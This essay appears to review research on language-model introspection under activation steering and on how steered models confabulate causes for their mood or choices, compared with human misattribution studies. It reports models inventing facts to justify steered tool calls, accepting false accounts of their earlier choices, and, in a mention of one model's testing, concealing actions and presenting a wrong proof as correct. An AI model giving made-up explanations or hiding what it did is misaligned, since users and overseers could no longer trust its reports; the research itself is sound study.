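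Correctly naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than correctly reporting that something changed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that adding a "bread" vector at a late layer makes the model likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. The paper also found that detection and naming work best at different layers and rely on largely separate mechanisms.

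Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found the same gap in a model that reads images as well as text, but also found an exception. They showed six such models a blank gray image and added concept vectors while the models answered. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injected thought in 61% of trials, compared with 9% for random vectors and 0% with no vector. But it named the exact concept in only 3.3%, less than the 8.7% when it was asked for the first word that came to mind.

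When asked about its thoughts, Gemma-3-27B reported a thought in 45% of trials and named the exact concept in 31%, with three false alarms in 972 sham runs. When asked instead for the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept only 3.3% of the time, so steering alone does not seem to explain the 31%. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that models never have access to the content of an injection, although Gemma was the only one of the six models to show the effect.

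### How much of this is a habit of saying yes?

Injection might make models more willing to agree with any claim that something strange is happening. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with blunt factual questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which the steered Qwen said yes 22.7% of the time. They found much stronger signs when they kept the wording of the experiment and changed only the claim.

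In one control, Qwen was told that a researcher could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. At one of the settings where its detection of injected thoughts looked most credible, the steered model said it could feel its hands 29% of the time. At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a bias toward answering yes doesn't explain all of its reports, but some of them do come from the way the question is set up.

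In another control, the steered model was asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it could read. It had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it reported an injection in the other model about as often as in itself.

At some early layers, the model made far more reports about itself than about another model, and in an earlier version of their paper Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote similarly long prompts about the model itself, its reports at those layers became rare too. With a short prompt about another model, reports about that model became much more common, though often still less common than the model's reports about itself.

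In smaller models, a bias toward answering "yes" can explain the whole effect. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured how far a vector moved Llama-3.1-8B toward "yes" and away from "no", using the scores the model computes before choosing a word. With the strongest vector at the earliest layer, the shift was 3.19 points when the question was about an injected thought and 3.22 when the correct answer was plainly no. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also reports that stronger injections increase this bias in small models without making them more sensitive to the injection, but notes that much larger models may not have the problem.

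To avoid the effect of a yes-bias, Hahami and colleagues asked the same Llama model which of ten sentences a researcher had altered. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers added the vector beyond roughly the first ten layers.

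These results seem to conflict with Ferrara's, in which eight open models, none with more than 15 billion parameters, could not detect whether anyone had altered their computation. One difference is that Hahami and colleagues told the model that one of the sentences contained an injected thought, so it didn't have to detect whether there had been an injection.

But that can't be the whole explanation. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three open models where in a text a concept vector had been injected, with ten positions and "none" as the possible answers. The models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, though one of them also reported a position in 37% of runs without an injection. Accuracy was low when the researchers put the concept word into the text instead of injecting the vector, so the models weren't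 just looking for an out-of-place word. The attention components that influenced whether a model reported a change were different from those that influenced where it placed the change. A model can evidently locate a change without being able to say what it is about.

### Noticing by reading back

Models can also notice steering by reading their own output. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the model wrote the word before it noticed anything.

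In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such interruptions on a larger scale. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward something irrelevant. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was supposed to explain how to calculate a probability but began listing ways to stand, sit and lie down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still on.

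Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models restarted successfully less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses, which might suggest that the model was detecting the vector.

McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of responses in which the steered model had corrected itself and gave them to an unsteered copy as the start of its own answer. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. Its corrections worked about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. So the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The steered model stayed on topic better after its own correction than after an equally long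 on-topic passage, so something besides the relevant text in its context may be helping.

A gloomy packing list would probably be harder to catch this way. A list of body positions plainly fails to answer a question about probability, but a packing list still answers the request even if it includes a gloomy remark that one towel will do. The model would have to notice that the tone was wrong.

Even then, rereading would tell the model only that the list is gloomy, not that anyone had added a vector.

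### From "something is odd" to a cause

To trace a change to its source, a model needs some information about what changed. A model that detects a gloomy shift in its tone can look for things that tend to make writing gloomy. If it detects only that something is odd, the cause could be an added vector, a confusing request or an unusual word in the prompt, and the signal doesn't distinguish among them.

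In the Lisbon conversation, the user describes the change in mood, and the remark about going alone seems to explain it. Even if the model had faintly detected the steering vector, a sense that something was odd would not be evidence against that explanation.

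## Telling an injected mood from one the conversation produced

To rule out the remark about going alone as the cause of its mood, the model in the Lisbon conversation would have to distinguish a mood produced by a vector from one produced by text. The few relevant experiments suggest that open models do this badly, which isn't surprising given where emotion vectors come from.

### Why "the conversation" is usually the right answer

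Researchers compute emotion vectors from the activations that text produces, and in ordinary use only text activates them. Anthropic describes the underlying representations as links between the contexts that trigger an emotion and the behavior that tends to follow. A model learns these representations because they help it predict human writing. When an experimenter adds a "gloomy" vector, the later layers receive roughly the signal that a sad message would have produced. That signal always came from text during training because, as Lindsey points out, models don't encounter injected vectors then.

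Bayes' rule shows how strongly this can favor the conversation as an explanation. If s is the model's state, then:

P(injection | s) / P(text | s) = [P(s | injection) / P(s | text)] × [P(injection) / P(text)]

Suppose researchers steer one conversation in a million, and a gloomy state is a thousand times more likely with steering than without it. When that state appears, the odds that it was injected are still only 1 to 1,000, so a model that always attributes it to the conversation will be right 99.9% of the time. In an experiment that steers half the conversations, the same model will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

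A model could identify an injected mood more reliably by checking whether its mood fits the text. Lindsey speculates that models notice injected concepts by making a similar comparison between what they represent and what the context would lead them to represent. An injected concept such as bread stands out in a conversation unrelated to food, but injected gloom stands out much less when the user has just mentioned traveling alone.

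An injection might also leave traces that text does not, such as an identical shift in the activations at every token. The probes in Ferrara's experiments could identify from the activations which vector had been present. But the experiments compared neutral text with and without a vector, and it is harder to distinguish injected sadness from the effect of a sad text.

### Injection, prompt or nothing

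In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injected concept from one introduced by the prompt. They kept Lindsey's scenario, in which a researcher announces that they can inject thoughts, but added trials in which they injected nothing and instead opened the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". Most of the 32 concepts were things like sushi, rivers and democracy, but they also included fear and bliss.

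In the injection trials, the researchers added the concept vector at every token of the closing question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For every model except Gemma-3-27B, they stopped adding it before the answer, because steering during the answer made the text unintelligible. The model began its reply with the number of its chosen option. The researchers tried many layers and strengths and reported the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately.

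Given two options, injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B rarely reported an injection when nothing had happened, and they detected a fair share of the real ones. Llama did substantially better than Claude had in Lindsey's study. But both models also reported injections in the trials where the only intervention was the text about being obsessed.

That alone is not a serious mistake, because a model that must choose between "someone put a thought in my mind" and "nothing happened" could reasonably pick the first after reading that it is obsessed with sushi.

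In the three-way test, the researcher told the model that a third of the trials involved an injection, a third a manipulated prompt, and a third neither. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and tended to answer "injection" regardless of what had happened. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B detected some injections in the two-way test but performed at chance on both kinds of intervention in the three-way test.

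The wording of the task changed the kind of error the model made. When the researchers presented the same task as a conversation in which the model had already replied "Ok.", Llama-3.1-70B attributed injections to the prompt about as often as it correctly identified them as injections. This resembles the Lisbon case because the model attributed an injected state to text. But the researchers had supplied the possible causes, and the injected states were concepts rather than moods.

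The prompted trials are an odd test of self-access, because a model can get them right without it. The instruction to obsess about sushi was in the transcript, and any reader could have identified it as a manipulated prompt. So part of the failure is that the models didn't use visible evidence. This casts doubt on their explanations in general, since a model that overlooks an obvious cause in the text is unlikely to weigh a subtle one correctly.

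The choice of injection layer is a bigger problem for the comparison. Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best when the researchers added the vector at layer 2 of 80. They had computed the vector from activations at the concept word, and activations that early in the network still mostly encode the word itself. Injecting "sushi" there is not very different from writing "sushi" across the question, so it would be surprising if the model could easily tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues searched as far as layer 79, but they selected settings for accurate detection. A later layer might produce fewer detections but separate the sources better. The Claude models would be the obvious ones to test, because they detect injections best when the vector is added about two-thirds of the way through the network, but researchers outside Anthropic can't inject vectors into them.

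Singh and colleagues claim that models may succeed in the two-way test because of a general sensitivity to irregularities, including irregular prompts. They don't conclude that models can't separate the two sources, and they think training could probably produce this ability. But they doubt that any method could separate the sources in every case, since for most injections some prompt would probably produce a similar hidden state.

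### Naming a thought while copying a sentence

Lindsey's own experiment on thoughts and text seems to contradict this. Because concept vectors come from activations on text, injecting one might make a model hallucinate the corresponding word in its input. To check, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and injected the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", over the sentence's tokens. Lindsey asked Claude in one prompt what word it was thinking about as it read the sentence, and in another to repeat the sentence.

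Lindsey ran 50 pairings of a sentence and a word. For the first prompt, another model judged which of ten words Claude's answer was closest to, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, Claude had to reproduce the sentence exactly. All nine Claude models succeeded at both tasks on the same pairing at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The results depended on the prompt, and removing the words "Answer immediately" made the Opus models considerably worse. Lindsey treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

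Attention has many components, called heads, that each retrieve different information from earlier tokens, and the model probably uses different heads to repeat a line than to report a thought. It may repeat a line using heads in early layers, where the residual stream still encodes the exact words, and report a thought using heads in later layers, which carry more abstract content. Lindsey also considers the possibility that both kinds of information occupy the same layers but lie along different directions. Either way, the model has to match the question to the right heads, which it does constantly in other tasks.

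With this ability alone, the model can't tell where the thought came from. Claude only had to name a word, and it would have given the same answer if the sentence had reminded it of bread in the ordinary way. Lindsey's experiment had no trials of that kind, and neither prompt included a question about the cause. A model in the Lisbon conversation could quote the user's message exactly, report feeling gloomy, and still attribute the gloom to the message. The accurate quotation would make that explanation more convincing.

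Under strong steering, the model also fails to keep thought and text separate. In the injected-thoughts trials, a strong "dust" vector led the model to report "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if there were one in front of it. The model can also mistake an injection for its own intention. When Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into Claude's response, Claude usually said afterward that it was an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word.

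### Access without a source

A model that mistakes the source of a state may still have access to the state. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) offers this as a possible reading of Singh and colleagues' result. Prompts change hidden states too, so the text about being obsessed with sushi and the sushi vector may both activate a representation of sushi in the model. If the model reports an injection in both cases, it may have read its state correctly and been wrong only about its cause.

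Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor the content of its states while being "oblivious to their provenance". They add that, conversely, a model could learn to recognize some telltale sign of injection without monitoring its states in any interesting sense.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model whether an injection had occurred. The text was the same with and without the vector. When the researchers described the method truthfully but gave no further information, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document on how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

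The model's late layers also carried traces of which emotional concept had been injected, though these were faint for "fear". The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, in shuffled order, and measured which one it favored at layer 62 of 64. With the "love" vector, "love" had a probability of 39%, compared with an average of 5% across all the injected concepts. For "fear", the figures were 10% and less than 2%.

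The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that a model can accept a false cause. In one condition, the researchers falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights to favor a concept, then asked whether it detected the finetuning. With the document about introspection, the model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when the researchers described the injection truthfully. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of a "yes" after an injection and the probability of a "no" without one, so at 84% accuracy, the probability of a "yes" after an injection must have been at least 68%.

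In each of those yes answers, the model correctly reported a change but misidentified its cause. The mistake is mild, since finetuning a model toward a concept and injecting that concept both tamper with the model. But it suggests that the model's sense of a change does little to narrow down the cause, and that the model draws most of its explanation from the question. When a user asks why the replies have become so bleak, the model can also draw on the conversation, which contains many possible causes.

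Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test whether their model could tell an injection from a manipulated prompt, so confusion about the source remains only a possible explanation for the failures in the three-way test. Whether that explanation is right would make little difference for the user in Lisbon, because a model with perfect access to its gloom but no information about where it came from would probably still attribute it to the remark about going alone.

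### An emotion or a situation?

A "gloomy" vector also might not represent gloom. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, compares two hypotheses about what emotion vectors represent. On the first, the "desperate" vector represents something that works like desperation and drives the model's behavior. On the second, the model represents features of the situation, such as how many options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and then continues as such situations usually do. People describe someone with no options left as desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would also capture that situation.

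The usual way of building the vectors can't separate these hypotheses. Claude's stories conveyed each emotion partly through the character's circumstances, so averaging over the stories captures both the emotion and the circumstances. The Tylenol test has the same ambiguity, because the danger to the user rose with the dose.

Peiris finds support for the situational hypothesis in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model's testing. In one set of tests, vectors for pleasant emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while vectors for unpleasant ones made it pause and reason. A "perfectionist" vector had the same restraining effect as a "paranoia" vector, although perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion. Peiris suggests that both vectors put the model in a situation that calls for care.

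In another test, the model tried to prove something that couldn't be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model struggled, dropped when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions, although people are often satisfied with wrong proofs.

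The conflict between the two sets of tests is a better argument, since unpleasant emotions seem to restrain the model in one set and precede cheating in the other. A defender of the emotional hypothesis can reply that paranoia and desperation are different emotions with different effects, but Peiris objects that such replies would make the hypothesis very hard to refute.

Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analyzed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many narrow features without starting from a list of emotions, and had found active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat in the same episodes, they would be missing something that matters for the model's behavior. That result still wouldn't settle what the "desperate" vector represents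 when it is active.

The emotion vectors may mostly reflect vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-based method with static word vectors, which assign each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these word vectors could also identify emotions in stories on new topics, even though the stories didn't name the emotion. Directions built from the stories did better than the static vectors for the emotion words alone, but those word vectors recovered much of the same information. This weakens the argument that a model must represent emotions because researchers can decode them from its activations. It doesn't explain why adding the emotion vectors changes a model's choices.

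### What the two readings predict about stated causes

The emotional and situational hypotheses suggest different answers to the question of why a model's tone changed. Peiris doesn't discuss such answers, and no published experiment appears to have tested the predictions below.

If the vector carries only an emotion, the model should still represent the conversation accurately. When asked about its gloom, it would search the conversation for something sad and find the user's remark about going alone. If the user had said nothing sad, the model would have to attribute its gloom to the task or its temperament, or report that it can't identify a cause.

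If the vector represents a situation, it may change the model's picture of the conversation. A "gloomy" vector might amount to "someone has been left alone with nothing to look forward to", and the model might then say that the user sounded abandoned, even if the user had only asked about towels. Similarly, a model steered with an "afraid" vector that represents "a threatening situation" might describe a threat in a friendly conversation. In both cases, the model would be misreporting what the user said as well as naming the wrong cause.

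A few existing results look like this. Under the pain vector, models that had read about a drawer wrote that they were trapped in it. In Ferrara's control, a steered model responded to a passage about a kitchen table by writing about being alone and worthless. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the late layers more often identified an injection of "fear" as "death", something to be afraid of, than as "fear". But steering also pushes models toward related words, which could explain all three results.

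In a better test, researchers would inject an emotion vector during a conversation with no emotional content, remove it, and then ask the model to summarize what the user said. In a separate run, they would instead ask what caused the change in tone. If the situational hypothesis is right, the summaries should include losses or threats that are absent from the sham runs. Researchers could also build two fear vectors, one from stories about illness and one from stories about losing a job. If the model mentioned health when explaining the effect of the first vector and work when explaining that of the second, the vectors would be carrying more than fear.

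## How models supply a cause for behavior they cannot trace

People also have to explain feelings and choices whose causes they can't observe. Psychologists have studied this in experiments where, as with steering, the experimenter knows the real cause. Three of these experiments, from 1962, 1977 and 2005, suggest what a steered model might do when a user asks about its mood.

### A feeling without an explanation

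In 1962, Schachter and Singer told male students that they were testing how a vitamin supplement affected eyesight. They actually injected the students with either adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and the hands shake, or salt water. They told some of the students on adrenaline what they would feel, told others nothing, and misled a third group by predicting numb feet, itching and a slight headache. Each student then waited with an actor posing as another participant. The actor either played with paper planes and a hula hoop or became increasingly angry about an intrusive questionnaire.

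Schachter and Singer proposed that bodily arousal isn't specific to any one emotion. In their account, someone who can't explain their pounding heart sees a giddy companion and takes the feeling for happiness. Someone who knows that a drug caused the pounding doesn't need the companion to explain it.

The students rated their happiness and their irritation, and their score was the first rating minus the second, from −4 to 4. With the cheerful actor, the misled students averaged 1.90 and the correctly informed ones 0.98, as the theory predicts. But the students injected with salt water averaged 1.61, not significantly different from the misled group. With the angry actor, even the uninformed students on adrenaline rated themselves as more happy than irritated.

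Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) points out that Schachter, in a 1962 paper with Wheeler, described the differences between adrenaline and placebo as borderline at best. In Schachter and Wheeler's follow-up, observers rated people on adrenaline as more amused by a film than people on a placebo, but again the difference was not significant. Schachter also complained in a letter that the "ns" (not significant) marks in four of the original tables were meaningless because nobody had run the tests.

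Marshall and Zimbardo repeated the cheerful version in 1979, with the dose adjusted for body weight in one group, and did not reproduce the effect. *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, a page of notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, calls the study infamous because later experiments couldn't replicate it. A 1994 study, *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal*, was more favorable. The researchers brought positive, negative or neutral ideas to participants' minds and then had them exercise or sit still. Participants who rated their mood some time after exercising, when they no longer had an obvious explanation for their arousal, responded much as Schachter and Singer would have predicted.

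There is some evidence that people interpret unexplained arousal using whatever is around them, but little of it comes from Schachter and Singer's famous experiment. Their test was also indirect, because they mostly inferred the misattribution from the students' moods and behavior.

### Reasons for stockings and faces

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and why. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. According to the summary in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), none of them mentioned position, and they made up reasons based on differences they thought they saw.

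Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked why they chose a pair of stockings can't observe the process that led to their choice, so they answer from shared beliefs about why someone would prefer one pair, such as its finer knit. If so, outsiders who only hear about the situation should give the same explanations, and in several of their studies outsiders did. These explanations can still be correct, since the plausible cause is often the real one.

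Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to defend choices they hadn't made. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photo before asking why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave confident and detailed reasons. Some of these reasons mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so they can't have been memories of how the participants chose.

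Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing AI-written answers, and 91% of 200 swaps went unreported. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But nine people who never objected during the task could describe the swap when asked later. Someone who doesn't object may still have noticed the swap, and the same caution applies to a model that accepts a user's account of what it did.

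### Steering a decision and reading the reasons

Two research groups have steered a model's decision and then examined the reasoning it wrote. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), the decision was whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service). The researchers computed a vector from the difference between activations before a tool call and those before a decision not to make one. They used it to push two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, toward or away from calling a tool. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

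Someone asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When steered toward a tool call, it wrote that the tool didn't match the request, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two other AI models compared each steered response with the unsteered one and sorted it into one of six categories. They agreed on the category for 249 of the roughly 355 reversed decisions. The table adds these up across both models and both benchmarks. The sixth category, for responses with no meaningful difference, is empty because every decision in the table changed.

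| What the steered reasoning did | Steered toward a tool call | Steered away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, default values or user intent | 108 | 4 |
| Acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Argued fluently, with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged and re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between the two actions | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

The reasoning justified the reversal fluently and without visible conflict in 24 of 249 cases, or about 10%. A reader would probably see nothing wrong more often than that, because the judges had to choose one category for each case, and a smooth argument that also made something up would usually count as invention. If all 112 cases of invention read smoothly, the figure would be 55%.

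Models steered toward a tool call invented support in 67% of the reversals, while models steered away from one did so in about 5%. This is probably because a tool call often requires specific values, which the model has to make up if the user didn't provide them, whereas declining to call a tool requires only a doubt. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen3-4B reasoned at length about whether the city needed a state after it, then replied that the request was incomplete.

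Unsteered models presumably also make up values when they wrongly call a tool, so some of the made-up values may be typical of bad tool calls in general. The judges also knew which response was steered, which could have made them more likely to see rationalization.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five smaller models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On most tasks, they could predict a model's answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. Steering along the direction used for this prediction while the model reasoned often changed the answer. In one case, the unsteered model reasoned correctly about a sentence involving Lionel Messi. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

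The researchers looked only at cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. The two main patterns were stating a false premise that supported the answer, as with Messi, and drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises. Any argument for a wrong answer must have a false premise or a faulty step, so finding these errors was inevitable. The more informative result is that the errors were often coherent, as in the Messi argument, which would hold if he played basketball.

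In both studies, the vector was active while the model wrote its reasoning, which came before the final decision. The steering may therefore have changed the answer partly through the false claim about Messi. A user who asks about a mood afterward is instead asking the model to explain behavior that has already happened.

### Claiming a choice after the fact

In a separate experiment, Wu had fifteen language models choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. In the next turn, Wu calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

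In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 chose between two responses and was then told that it had preferred the other one. It caught the error in 99 of 100 trials. In the remaining trial, it first chose response B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the request directly and dismissed B as a confusing tangent. This looks very much like Johansson's participants explaining why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected.

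The models had an advantage over the people because their first answer was still in the conversation. To test how much they relied on its wording, Wu had them first give only a letter, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, even though the letter it had chosen was still in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six caught nearly every error in both versions.

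Lindsey's experiment with a planted word comes closer to steering, because Lindsey changed the model's activations and then asked the model about something it had apparently said. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked about the word in the next turn, Claude was less likely to call it an accident if Lindsey had injected the vector for that word over the tokens of the original sentence, as if Claude had already been thinking of it. When Claude said the word was intentional, it also explained why the word had come to mind.

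Claude hadn't chosen the word, so it had to invent the explanation. In one published example, it gave a plausible reason and stuck to it. In the other, which involved "bread", it noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairings of a sentence and a word. A vector for a different random word didn't have the same effect, so the injection had to match the word Claude had supposedly said. Timing also mattered, since Claude still called the word an accident when Lindsey injected the matching vector only during the follow-up question. This suggests that Claude checked the word against its activations from before the reply, where the injection had made it look as if Claude had intended to say it.

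A model may be able to consult an earlier state in this way and still get the cause wrong. By analogy, if a "gloomy" vector was active before a bleak sentence, the model could take the sentence as intended and therefore assume it had an ordinary reason.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested models' explanations for a choice that came down to chance. The study gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run up to that point had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that differed from the others. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

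Shkolnikov then let random sampling produce a choice and added it to the conversation. The models favored that option as "their" choice in about 99% of runs, and their explanations matched it. If one run produced option 3 and another option 7, nothing in the model beforehand could account for the difference, so a reason for choosing 3 over 7 would have to be made up afterward.

The models did better when the real reason was in the text. In a control, the prompt stated that the model had chosen option 8 because it was an even-numbered option, and the later explanation repeated this. A steering vector leaves no such statement to repeat. The evidence on explanations is fairly thin. The models had to begin their answer with "I chose index N because", and the scoring relied on the number they gave for N. The scores are therefore better evidence that the explanations were about the right option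 than of how good the reasons were.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose the researcher switches off the vector, and right after that the user planning a trip to Lisbon asks why the replies have become so bleak. No experiment has traced the computation that produces the model's answer, but the results so far suggest how that computation might work.

The model first draws on the conversation, including its own line about needing only one towel. What a model has already written has a measurable pull on what it writes next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong set the model's first answer to either yes or no and measured the effect on the second:

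κ = ℓ(yes first) − ℓ(no first)

Here ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers yes to the second question, so κ is zero if the first answer makes no difference. The two conversations differed in a single token, yet the first answer shifted the second. Removing one direction from the residual stream left at most 17% of this effect in any model. A yes to one question can also make a yes to another less likely, so the shift isn't always toward consistency.

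The model then has to respond to the user's correct premise that its tone has changed. Most of the models in Wu's experiment objected to a false statement about their choice because they could check it against their own words. The Lisbon model has nothing to object to, since the transcript supports the premise and shows that its replies are bleak.

The question also asks for a reason, and models are much more likely to give one when asked. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), models answered factual questions by choosing among several candidates, each with a short profile. They explained what a rejected candidate's profile lacked on 20.8% of questions without being asked and on 72.5% when asked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. This rate was nearly the same whether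 or not Rastogi asked for a reason, so asking produced many more false reasons mainly because it produced more reasons.

The model has learned from human writing that people become gloomy when they are lonely, bored or disappointed, so it can next look for something similar in the conversation to explain its bleak replies. The user's remark about going alone fits. The steering vector would be a better explanation, but nobody has mentioned it in the conversation.

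Finally, the model writes an explanation that connects the remark to the mood. Another run might produce a different cause, but whichever one it gives becomes part of the conversation. Armstrong's and Shkolnikov's results suggest that if the user asks a follow-up question, the model will be influenced by its first explanation and may defend it.

This account makes a prediction that resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Let T be the transcript, q the question, c a possible cause and v the vector. If the vector is off during the answer and the model relies entirely on the text, then:

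P(c | T, q, v) = P(c | T, q)

In other words, an unsteered copy of the model given the same transcript would cite the remark as the cause just as often. A difference between the two rates would mean that traces of the vector had affected the steered model's explanation. That explanation wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since in Lindsey's experiment such a trace led Claude to report choosing a word it hadn't chosen.

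If the steering vector is still active while the model explains its mood, it can also affect which cause the model names. Sun, Yan and colleagues steered models along a direction running from unpleasant to pleasant as the models answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, 2026). The strongest steering in each direction moved the average pleasantness of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to 0.73 points below baseline and 0.75 above it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering affects behavior partly by making words with a matching emotional tone more likely. A model steered toward gloom might then explain its mood with a sad cause, such as loneliness, rather than a dull one, such as the length of the list.

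### Why the conversation, the task or a trait

The conversation is probably the easiest of the three to blame. It contains specific events, and people usually explain a mood by something that happened. The user's remark is also close to the bleak reply, so the two make a short, coherent story. Outside experiments, this explanation is usually right, so a model can give it without reasoning badly.

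If nobody has said anything sad, a steered model can still blame its mood on the task. Almost any task can be described as difficult, repetitive or unclear, and a reader can't easily prove that it wasn't. In the salon example, steering made Qwen3-4B decline to call the tool, and the model explained that the request lacked a state. The request did give the city without a state, but the unsteered model had made the call anyway. Similarly, a packing list may really be tedious without having caused any gloom.

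A model can attribute its mood to a stable trait with even less support from the conversation. Developers train models to describe themselves as, for instance, curious or careful, and a model can repeat such a description without examining anything. Lindsey makes this point about a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because it learned to say so in training. "I've always leaned toward the melancholy" seems to be the same kind of report. But a trait is a poor explanation for a sudden change, because it should have affected the earlier replies too. A model may therefore be more likely to cite its temperament when a user asks why it is gloomy than when a user asks why it became gloomy.

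Training can also lead a model to deny having moods or to say it doesn't know. When no explanation stands out, it might instead give a stock answer, as models did when they guessed "apple" for concepts they couldn't identify.

### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these experiments changed a model's mood and then asked for the cause. Esakkiraja et al. and Cox et al. steered decisions and studied the accompanying reasoning. Wu and Shkolnikov asked for explanations but didn't steer anything. Lindsey injected a concept and asked about the model's behavior, but the behavior was a single word that the model hadn't produced, and the question was whether that word was intentional.

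The main finding that carries over from the human studies to models is that a fluent reason can accompany behavior it didn't cause. The model experiments show this for steered decisions, planted words and random choices, and it would be surprising if moods were an exception. But we can't infer from the human studies how often this would happen in models, or which causes they would give most often.

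The shoppers could see the position of the stockings and could have considered it as a cause. A steered model doesn't see the vector in its text, so its mistake is easier to excuse. The comparison with the swapped faces is weak because people forget what they saw, while a model's earlier answer stays in the conversation. This is why most of Wu's models were much harder to fool.

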